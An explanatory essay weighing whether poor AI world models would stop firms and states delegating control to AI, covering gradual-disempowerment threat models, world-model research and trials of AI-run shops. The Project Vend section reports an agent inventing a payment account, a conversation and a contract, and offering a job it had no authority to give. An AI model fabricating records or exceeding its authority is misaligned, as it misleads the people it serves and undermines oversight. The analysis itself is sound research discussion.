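# Would poor world models stop firms and states from handing control to AI?

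## What is the argument that poor world models would stop AI delegation?

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as people hand work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) in many small steps, without any seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* as an alternative to the sudden takeover in most AI risk scenarios. In their account, firms, ministries and media companies replace people with software for ordinary reasons, until people can no longer control the outcome.

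One objection to this account, the stall argument, is that AI understands the real world too poorly for delegation to go far. It would make serious and obvious mistakes, so firms and governments would stop handing it decisions long before people lost control.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and states serve people fairly well at present: people act deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and states and firms depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has to keep them alive, reasonably educated and willing to cooperate. A firm cannot easily do what its staff refuse to do. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". This dependence is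 easy to overlook because nobody has yet seen a society without it.

When AI does the work, firms and states no longer depend on people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens have a say. People who lose their jobs are also less able to push back, because they cannot strike and have less spending to withhold in a boycott. Losing influence in one area also weakens people in others. For example, firms that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, which brings them more money. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, stresses in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that this scenario can happen even if every AI system follows its instructions and none of them collude.

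Kulveit and colleagues name several incentives for handing control to AI, the most important of which is competitive pressure: a firm or state that keeps people in a role is at a disadvantage if its rivals use AI. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about things like investment and supply chains, so firms with strict human oversight would lose ground to firms that cede control. Another incentive is that AI is easier to scale, since a human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy a working AI system as soon as it has the hardware. Governance gaps strengthen both incentives, because AI develops faster than regulators can adapt.

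Governments face similar pressures. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight and then fail to deliver it, whichever party is in power, because a state that kept the promise would fall behind. He also expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for chatbots. This might improve government in the short run, since good politicians already rely heavily on advisers.

### World models, grounding and delegation

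A world model is an internal representation of some part of reality that lets a person or system track its state and predict what an action will do. A shop owner uses one when she decides each evening how much milk to order. She has a rough idea of how many cartons are in the fridge, how fast they sell, and what would happen if she ordered forty on the eve of a holiday. *Business World Model* (2026) gives the example of rats that learn a mental map of a maze and then reach the food faster. It describes the modern version as a model that an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a bank account, uses to "dry run" scenarios before it acts.

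Researchers use the term "world model" inconsistently. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict the effects of actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines it more exactly, starting from a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent receives a partial observation of the environment's state and picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state with probability P(next state | current state, action). A world model is the agent's own approximation of this loop, including the hidden state, how observations arise from it, and how actions change it.

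*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) separates two ways such a model can go wrong. The agent may misread the present, for instance when the shop's records show thirty cartons but the fridge holds twelve. Or it may read the present correctly but predict the future badly, for instance by expecting ordinary sales on a day when the whole street is away.

Grounding is the connection between a system's representations and the things they are about, kept accurate by observation and feedback. The shopkeeper grounds her idea of the stock by opening the fridge and counting. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a loop in which an observation corrects the model's internal state after each step. If nobody counts the cartons, small errors from theft, breakage and late deliveries add up, and the records stop matching what is in the fridge, however well the software reasons about them.

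If the shopkeeper lets software place the order, she is delegating. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) gives the simplest definition, which is transferring the authority to carry out a task to a system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds further conditions, including a transfer of responsibility and accountability. Control depends on who settles the decision, so delegation here means letting an AI system make or effectively settle decisions that a person used to make. If the shopkeeper still taps "approve" every evening but has not looked at an order for months, she has delegated the ordering, and the same is true of a minister who reads out whatever the chatbot drafted.

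### The stall argument in five steps

No single author appears to have set out the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction, though parts of it are in print. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a scientist and writer, are known for doubting AI's grasp of the world. Marcus considers generative AI too flawed to be transformative, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). He wrote in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* that he would not "entrust global infrastructure" to the models of 2025.

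The published work closest to the full argument is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They predict that market forces will keep people in charge because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", and they call the risks of end-to-end automation a natural check on ceding control. Their claim is about poor control in general, of which poor world models are only one cause. They concede that if a person must approve every AI decision, usually either the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp or the firm loses to a less careful rival. They expect audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs to provide most of the control instead, and a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

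Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Firms and states delegate because AI performs better than the people it replaces.
2. AI with a poor world model performs worse than people at running real affairs.
3. People see the resulting failures and blame the AI for them.
4. Those who chose to delegate suffer from the failures and pull back.
5. They pull back before people have lost control for good.

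Step 1 fits what Kulveit and colleagues write about better and faster decisions in business. But in discussing culture, they expect people to adopt AI for its low cost even where the quality is lower, which conflicts with step 1. Firms also often buy things that are worse but cheaper. A defender could reply that "performs better" should include price and speed. That would answer the objection to step 1, but step 2 would then have to mean that a poor world model makes AI worse even after counting the savings. This is a much stronger claim, and examples of AI making silly mistakes do not establish it.

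Step 2 is probably true of some work and false of other work. It can look true almost by definition, because *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) measures the value of a world model by the quality of the decisions it enables, and on that measure a poor model is one that leads to poor decisions. But a model can be poor about one part of reality and good about another. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* requires faithfulness only about what is relevant to the decision, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* likewise does not require a model to capture every aspect of the environment. An AI that would misjudge whether a sofa fits through a door may still be excellent at negotiating a contract with the removal company. The comparison with people matters too, since managers and officials also work from outdated records and reports they only half understand. The strength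 of the argument therefore depends on the share of important decisions for which step 2 is true.

How easily people can see harm and assign blame for it (step 3) varies by industry. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media. When a self-driving car hits someone, people can trace the harm to the product fairly easily, and the company's reputation suffers at once. The algorithms that choose what users see on social media may also do harm, but researchers still dispute how and how much, and regulators have been slow to act. Duvenaud also expects the early period of disempowerment to look good to most people, with cheaper goods and much better services, and people who are doing well have little reason to look for a loss of influence. A lesser obstacle is that employees who quietly correct the software's errors hide them from the manager who bought it.

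Whether anyone pulls back (step 4) depends on the borne loss, meaning the share of an error's harm that falls on whoever chose to delegate. Self-driving cars are a good example for the stall argument. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies and find that the safer ones did better in the market. Waymo, the most cautious, leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think the link is causal, which is hard to doubt in Cruise's case. But four companies is a small sample, and a regulator imposed Cruise's loss, so it is weak evidence about what markets do without regulation. They also list industries, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and garment-making, where owners left workers and customers to bear the harm from poor safety for years. Those races to the bottom ended when regulation made the owners bear the losses.

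The journalist Timothy B. Lee defends something close to step 4 in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025). He was responding to a warning by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers that firms, governments and armies might have to cut back on human checking of AI decisions or lose to competitors. Lee points out that banks, hospitals and aircraft makers could already move faster by dropping reviews, but they keep them because the people who sign off on a bad decision face financial, professional and legal consequences. He adds that even a very clever system lacks context, such as what a customer told the chief executive in private, so people will still need to comment on its plans. His argument is persuasive for the industries he names, but it has little bearing on decisions that harm people who cannot punish the decision-maker.

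Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accidents mostly hurt the country that allowed them, so governments have no clear reason to race each other into careless adoption. They compare AI to nuclear power, which provoked a strong public backlash in many countries and, unlike nuclear weapons, never set off an arms race. But they leave out military AI, where rivalry between states would probably matter most.

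Step 5 is about timing. Tom Davidson, a critic of the 2025 paper, asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why people could not respond to the problems as they emerge. He argues that a slow process gives people time to understand what is going wrong, and that if everyone stood to lose power, everyone would have a strong reason to act. Only part of his case supports the stall argument. His main objections are that human owners would keep the income from AI and that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want from it, would warn people of trouble and help them coordinate. The second objection assumes superhuman AI advisers, so someone who thinks AI will stay incompetent cannot rely on it.

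Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about timing by arguing that people's means of correction weaken while they are still needed, because economic, political and cultural losses worsen one another. Mowshowitz adds that a point of no return could pass well before any visible disaster. He quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who estimated that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty, partly because robotics is difficult. These numbers are guesses, but they raise a possible problem for the stall argument. AI's clumsiness in the physical world might delay the harm everyone would notice without delaying the loss of control that leads to it.

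### Never starting, stalling partway, or only arriving late

"Poor world models would stop delegation" could mean three different things, and they call for different evidence.

On the strongest reading of the argument, firms and states never start delegating important decisions to AI. Steps 1 and 2 would nearly be enough to show this, provided that firms and states can tell in advance, or from small trials, that the AI can't do the job well enough. There would then be no large failures to notice and no delegation to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where regulation was not an obstacle. This is consistent with delegation never starting, but also with the early years of a slow start.

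Alternatively, delegation starts and then stalls partway. In Lee's picture, AI agents do routine tasks and people keep the higher-level decisions. The five steps imply that people would take back the decisions where errors are visible, traceable and harmful to whoever delegated. Decisions whose errors are diffuse or fall on outsiders would stay with the AI, and some of those could matter a great deal for who holds influence over a society. A partial stall therefore wouldn't necessarily leave the most important decisions in human hands. It might stop disempowerment in aviation, for example, but not in the media or in a benefits office.

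On the weakest reading of the argument, poor world models only delay delegation. Engineers are working to improve them, and once they succeed, competitive pressure returns and nothing in the five steps would hold it back again. Some of the people who expect slow adoption seem to accept this. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan himself foresees chief executives deferring to AI on most big decisions over decades. For a long time, a firm couldn't tell a stall from a delay, because in both cases the manager cancels the AI project and keeps the staff. The difference would show when a better system came on sale, and it would depend partly on whether the firm had kept training people. Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in human skills to fall as soon as people anticipate automation, which could happen well before the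 AI works well.

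## Do current AI systems lack models of the world, and of which parts?

Step 2 of the stall argument matters only if current AI has a poor world model. Marcus and LeCun both think it does, but they mean different things by "world model", so evidence against one's claim may not count against the other's.

### Marcus's record and LeCun's forecast

*Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (Marcus, June 2025) defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of some set of things. Examples include a database of people's addresses and a chess program's record of the board, which it updates after every move. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn to continue text, and nobody builds a world model into them. Marcus argues that training doesn't produce one either.

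Marcus's main example is chess. LLMs play the opening moves decently, because many books and websites contain them, but by the middle of the game they lose track of the pieces and make illegal moves. ChatGPT told Marcus, correctly and in detail, that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that very move in a game that a reader sent him. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 model to make illegal moves within four and six moves. Marcus repeated the general criticism that December, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*.

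Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun defines a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. He complained that companies are selling AI agents although almost none of these agents can predict the outcome of their own actions. A few months before the lecture, he told an audience at Davos that LLMs succeed because "language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He pointed to the lack of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars as evidence that the physical world is harder. LeCun has a commercial interest in this view, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models of the kind he describes.

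In the case of the shop, Marcus would want to know whether the software keeps a correct count of the milk cartons, and LeCun whether it can predict what happens if it orders forty more. A system can have either ability without the other. A stock spreadsheet records the cartons but predicts nothing, while a sales forecast may be accurate without tracking the stock. Marcus notes the difference in a footnote. He suspects that a function for predicting the next state won't be enough for human-level AI, though he concedes that a broad enough notion of "state" might cover his own definition too.

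### What researchers found inside small networks

The best-known evidence against Marcus comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small network, now known as Othello-GPT, that learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or told that there was a board. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple program, that could work out what was on each square from the network's internal activity. When they edited that activity, the network's moves changed as though the board had changed, so it was using the information.

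*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same network and found that a very simple probe works well if it labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. In 2025, Marcus accepted Othello as the only solid case he had seen of a generative AI system maintaining a full model of even modest complexity.

Later work made the result look more fragile. One of the two Othello networks learned from about 130,000 championship games and the other from more than 20 million synthetic games, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether each network treats two different openings that lead to the same board as the same position. The network trained on synthetic games mostly did,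 and it kept playing almost perfectly when the researchers forced unusual moves on it. The network trained on championship games usually didn't, and it failed as soon as play became unusual. A likely reason is that strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games show only a small part of what can happen. Many business records have the same gap, because they show what competent staff did but rarely what would have followed from a foolish decision.

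In a more famous experiment from the same paper, Vafa and colleagues took pick-up and drop-off points from New York taxi data, generated routes across Manhattan's 4,580 intersections, and trained networks to predict the next turn. Some networks learned from shortest routes and one learned from random wandering. They all scored very well on ordinary tests. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the true shortest path.

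The researchers then checked whether two routes to the same corner led the network to allow the same onward journeys, as they should if it has a coherent map. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the random-wandering network scored 0.50 and the shortest-route network 0.10. A street map reconstructed from the random-wandering network's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with other legal turns at random, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. For the random-wandering network, 74% of routes were still valid even when they replaced 75% of the turns.

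For two years this was a standard example of good behaviour without understanding. Then Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the wandering network and found a good map of Manhattan. They could reliably read off the taxi's position at 99.6% of intersections and, in 89% of cases, which intersection a turn would lead to. They also edited the network's activity so that it represented the taxi at a different corner next to its destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then chose the correct turn from the new corner.

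The network failed because it lost track of its position on the map. This happened on long trips when the destination was still far away, a situation almost absent from its training. The signal for its current position weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In the shortest-route networks, however, the researchers could reliably read the position at fewer than a fifth of intersections, so the original diagnosis of a poor map seems right for those networks.

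An AI system can fail because it has no model of the world or because it has one but loses track of its place in it. The result is the same for the user, but the difference matters somewhat for the stall argument, because a system that loses its place may need only better tracking, which engineers can often add from outside.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned from maps to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then gave it examples of gravitational force and had it predict the rest. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas that best fitted the network's answers differed between five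 samples of solar systems and made no physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn et al., 2026) traced much of this failure to design choices. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network then represented orbits as ellipses, as Kepler had. They found an almost exact representation of gravitational force only when they restricted the network to the last two positions.

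The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions than the network that had learned gravity, because it was less sensitive to noise. A customer who compared the two on familiar orbits would therefore buy the ellipse-fitting one. The researchers speculate that the gravity-learning network would do better in situations unlike its training data, which is plausible, but they did not show it. The case is a problem for step 2, which infers poor performance directly from a shallow model.

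These were all small networks trained on one kind of data, so we can infer little from them about what a frontier model can do. The 2024 study also tested some general LLMs of the time. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, solved every seating puzzle in the study when the clues fixed the full arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

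### A theorem about capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) works out what any agent must have learned if it is good at reaching many goals, however its developers built it. Its definition of a world model is close to LeCun's, but stated in probabilities.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose someone wants to know how likely a sticky door is to open when a robot pushes it. They ask the robot to push the door n times and let it choose between two goals, having the door open at most k times or having it open more than k times. The robot has to commit to one goal with its first move, and a competent robot will pick the likelier one. Repeating the offer with different values of k shows where the robot's choice switches. If it switches at around 30 openings in 100 pushes, the door opens about 30% of the time. The robot's choices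 reveal this probability, so the information must be somewhere in the robot.

Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the error of this estimate. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For a door that opens half the time and an agent with a δ of 10%, the error is at most about 24 percentage points when n is 11, and 7.5 points when n is 101. An agent that can handle goals with more steps must therefore have learned a more accurate model.

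The result relies on strict assumptions that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it can see everything relevant. Business doesn't meet these assumptions, because prices and laws change, a bankrupt firm can't return to where it was, and rivals hide their plans. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose partly at random, although the estimates for random agents are worse. Richens and colleagues also tried the method in an artificial world of 20 states. They recovered a fairly accurate model on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

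Two exceptions matter for delegation. An agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any model, and a lot of narrow software may work this way. The limit on the error is also loose for rare events. If a supplier goes bankrupt once in a thousand orders, an agent can do well on most goals while being badly wrong about that chance. Firms often keep experienced people to handle such events.

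The theorem supports LeCun's general view that an agent can't pursue varied, long-range goals without predictive knowledge. Richens and colleagues also conclude that agents will struggle wherever nobody can learn how the environment works. But the theorem counts against the idea that a system trained mainly on text must lack predictive knowledge. If an AI agent reliably completes long and varied tasks in an environment, it has probably learned how that environment behaves. This inference applies only to that environment, so skill with spreadsheets is no evidence of skill in a kitchen.

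### Software and screens

It therefore makes sense to divide the world into four parts. The physical part is objects, bodies and space, and the digital part is files, code and what happens on a screen. The social part is what people believe, want and are likely to do. The institutional part is the rules, records, roles and promises that make up organisations. These parts overlap (an invoice is both a file and a claim on somebody's money), but AI's abilities differ a lot between them.

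AI is strongest in the digital part. The clearest evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, tried it on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of the games. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and at its maximum effort setting it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

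Astra's method is more relevant here than its score. As it played, it wrote itself notes in shorthand. One recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, that the player was carrying nothing, and that it was facing west. This is very close to the updatable record that Marcus said LLMs lack, except that it is in the notes rather than in the network. In a separate set-up where Astra could run code, it wrote one program to model moving patrols in a maze and another to check the predictions against what happened. The first program makes predictions in LeCun's sense, and the second provides the grounding that keeps them accurate.

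Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects a model to the test, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With ARC Prize's standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, its best score was 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the common comparison of the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). So the low scores were partly due to missing memory rather than a missing world model, much as with the lost taxi. The score from the better harness is probably more relevant to a firm, since a firm can choose its own set-up.

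Long-term memory within a task has also improved. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of finding items in texts of up to about half a million tokens (word fragments), and 96.3% for texts of up to about a million (cited in Willison 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*).

Ordinary software is messier than these games, which have fixed rules and definite goals. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% for Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is good, but a bookkeeper with that success rate would need supervision. Success is uneven even among games. In July 2026, the blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) still rated LLMs as barely novices at chess. The post predates Astra, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

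### Objects and hands

A benchmark from November 2026 shows that LeCun exaggerated somewhat when he told his audience at Brown that current AI systems are "completely helpless" in the physical world. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine leading models control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models wrote code to direct the robot while separate software kept it balanced. They had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, then attempted the tasks in rooms with changed layouts and lighting.

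Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of Astra, came first with 71.0 points out of 100 and fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a toy piano. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after the testers told them it was fragile.

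Grasping was the persistent problem. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without using its fingers. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to a poor model of objects and how much to poor control of a hand. In another experiment, with real robot arms, the group Robocurve had the same Astra model stand three bottles upright. With better control software, and presumably the same knowledge of bottles, the model went from succeeding in five of ten attempts to all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

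Specialised robots do better than general models working through a simulated body. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes 15 challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson set in areas such as opening doors and handling laundry. He expected them to take years, but the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. But a demonstration is easier than reliable daily work, and the research group Epoch AI notes in a 2026 review that the large majority of industrial robots in use still follow scripts or human operators. For now, handling objects is the clearest case where step 2 is true.

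### People and organisations

There is much less good evidence about the social part. Marcus collected some embarrassing failures in 2025. Google's AI advised people who saw their best friend kissing the friend's own wife to stay calm and avoid immediate confrontation. In a test by the computer scientist Vered Shwartz, AI systems described a scene in which a monkey climbs into a moving bus, snatches a bag and leaves, but they did not mention the theft. These are anecdotes about older models, and someone could collect impressive successes just as easily.

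Most systematic tests don't focus on how well AI deals with people. The section on AI agents in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists six benchmarks, and only one of them, τ-bench, is mainly about dealing with people. Another language model simulates the customers in τ-bench, and it may be more patient and predictable than real customers. LeCun's criticism doesn't help much here either. If language is the easy part, AI should be fairly good at the large share of social life that takes place in words. It is reasonable to expect AI to be good at ordinary conversation and worse at predicting what a particular person will do next month, but nobody has measured the second ability well.

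With institutions, it matters whether the knowledge is general or local. General knowledge, such as tax law, accounting standards and how a tender works, is widely available in public documents, and the AI Index tracks model performance on tests of tax, corporate finance and case law. Local knowledge includes who in a firm may sign a contract, which supplier the firm is in dispute with, and what the sales director promised a customer on the phone last week. It changes constantly, and often nobody writes it down. Timothy B. Lee expects AI to go on lacking this context. A more capable model won't fix the problem by itself, because the information isn't in its training data and may not be in any file it can open.

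Missing information does less damage if the system recognises the gap and asks. Marcus argued in 2025 that language models often make something up instead. His examples include a newspaper's summer reading list that credited real authors with invented books, and legal briefs that cited nonexistent cases.

Those cases involved older models, and a model that can search a firm's files should need to guess less often. But it can still guess who approved a payment and record the guess as fact, and other people or programs will then rely on it.

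In late 2026, AI systems' world models are weakest on handling physical objects and on the local, unwritten workings of institutions. They are probably weak on rare events in every domain, and the social part has been measured too poorly to judge. Step 2 looks true of a care worker's job and false of a growing share of work inside software, where an agent can see the result of each action and correct itself. Most managerial work falls between these, because the manager acts through email and spreadsheets but depends on facts about people, stock and promises that may never be recorded in the software. Benchmarks rarely test that combination, so trials in which an AI runs an actual business are more informative than any of the scores above.

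## What happens when an AI is put in charge of a business?

Since 2025, researchers have let AI agents run several small businesses, mostly with real money and real customers. Almost all the businesses lost money, but only some of the losses came from a poor model of the world.

### Anthropic's office shop

The first shop was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the nickname Claudius, ran it for about a month in 2025. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Claudius chose the products, set the prices, ordered stock and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web and keep notes, and it needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long to process at once. Staff from Andon Labs, a start-up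 that tests AI agents, filled the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

Claudius lost money, although it did parts of the job well. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods when a customer asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused to supply anything dangerous. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After a joke order for a tungsten cube made metal cubes popular in the office, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its steepest loss came from buying a lot of them and selling them for less than it had paid.

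Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When one employee questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius made up a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that software can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which someone had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused it.

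Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. But it also thought AI middle managers may arrive soon, because better tools and instructions would probably fix many of Claudius's failures. It pointed out that such a manager would only have to be competitive with people at a lower cost in some cases, not perfect.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which tested that prediction. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had a customer database, a web browser, an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Anthropic also gave it an AI manager, Seymour Cash, and an AI colleague that made T-shirts and other merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

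One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure for new requests. Anthropic made Claudius look up the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices rose and its promised waits grew longer, but both became more realistic because Claudius was checking the facts instead of guessing.

The AI manager helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but refunds tripled, and it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It and Claudius sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. The manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

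Staff kept finding new ways to lead the agents into mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were keen until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as its security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. After a confused vote on the AI manager's name, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive.

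In the one trial where an AI agent made money, the profits also depended on fairly easy conditions and a lot of human supervision. Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. By contrast, when reporters at the Wall Street Journal took over a machine, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase, and people often had to rescue it from awkward situations with customers.

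### A gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop on Union Street in San Francisco. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna forecast a profit within three months soon after the opening, but the founders thought this unlikely.

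Luna's break-even estimate also looks doubtful. It calculated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. If "earn" meant sales, that figure was far too low. The bzh.life article puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $250 a day. One clerk on $22 an hour costs another $176 for eight hours, which would leave $74 for the goods and everything else.

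Luna ran the shop erratically from day to day. It kept ordering candles in every size and scent, the New York Times found on a visit summarised in Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). It bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom but put them on sale instead. Mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days. The goods had no price tags, so customers had to pick up a telephone to ask Luna the price.

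In August, an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts was dismissed on Luna's recommendation. According to Stan, Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and judge whether the employee was still suitable. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, though headlines presented this as an AI firing a person. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

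By September, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot. The reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. When the reporter asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna answered that the shop didn't sell lollipops. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist, but he also called Luna a "decent manager". Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up.

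The Stockholm café opened in the same month under an agent named Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. The café started with a little over $21,000. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, an Associated Press report, describes a competent start in which Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona also interviewed applicants by phone and made the job offers itself, according to Fortune (2026).

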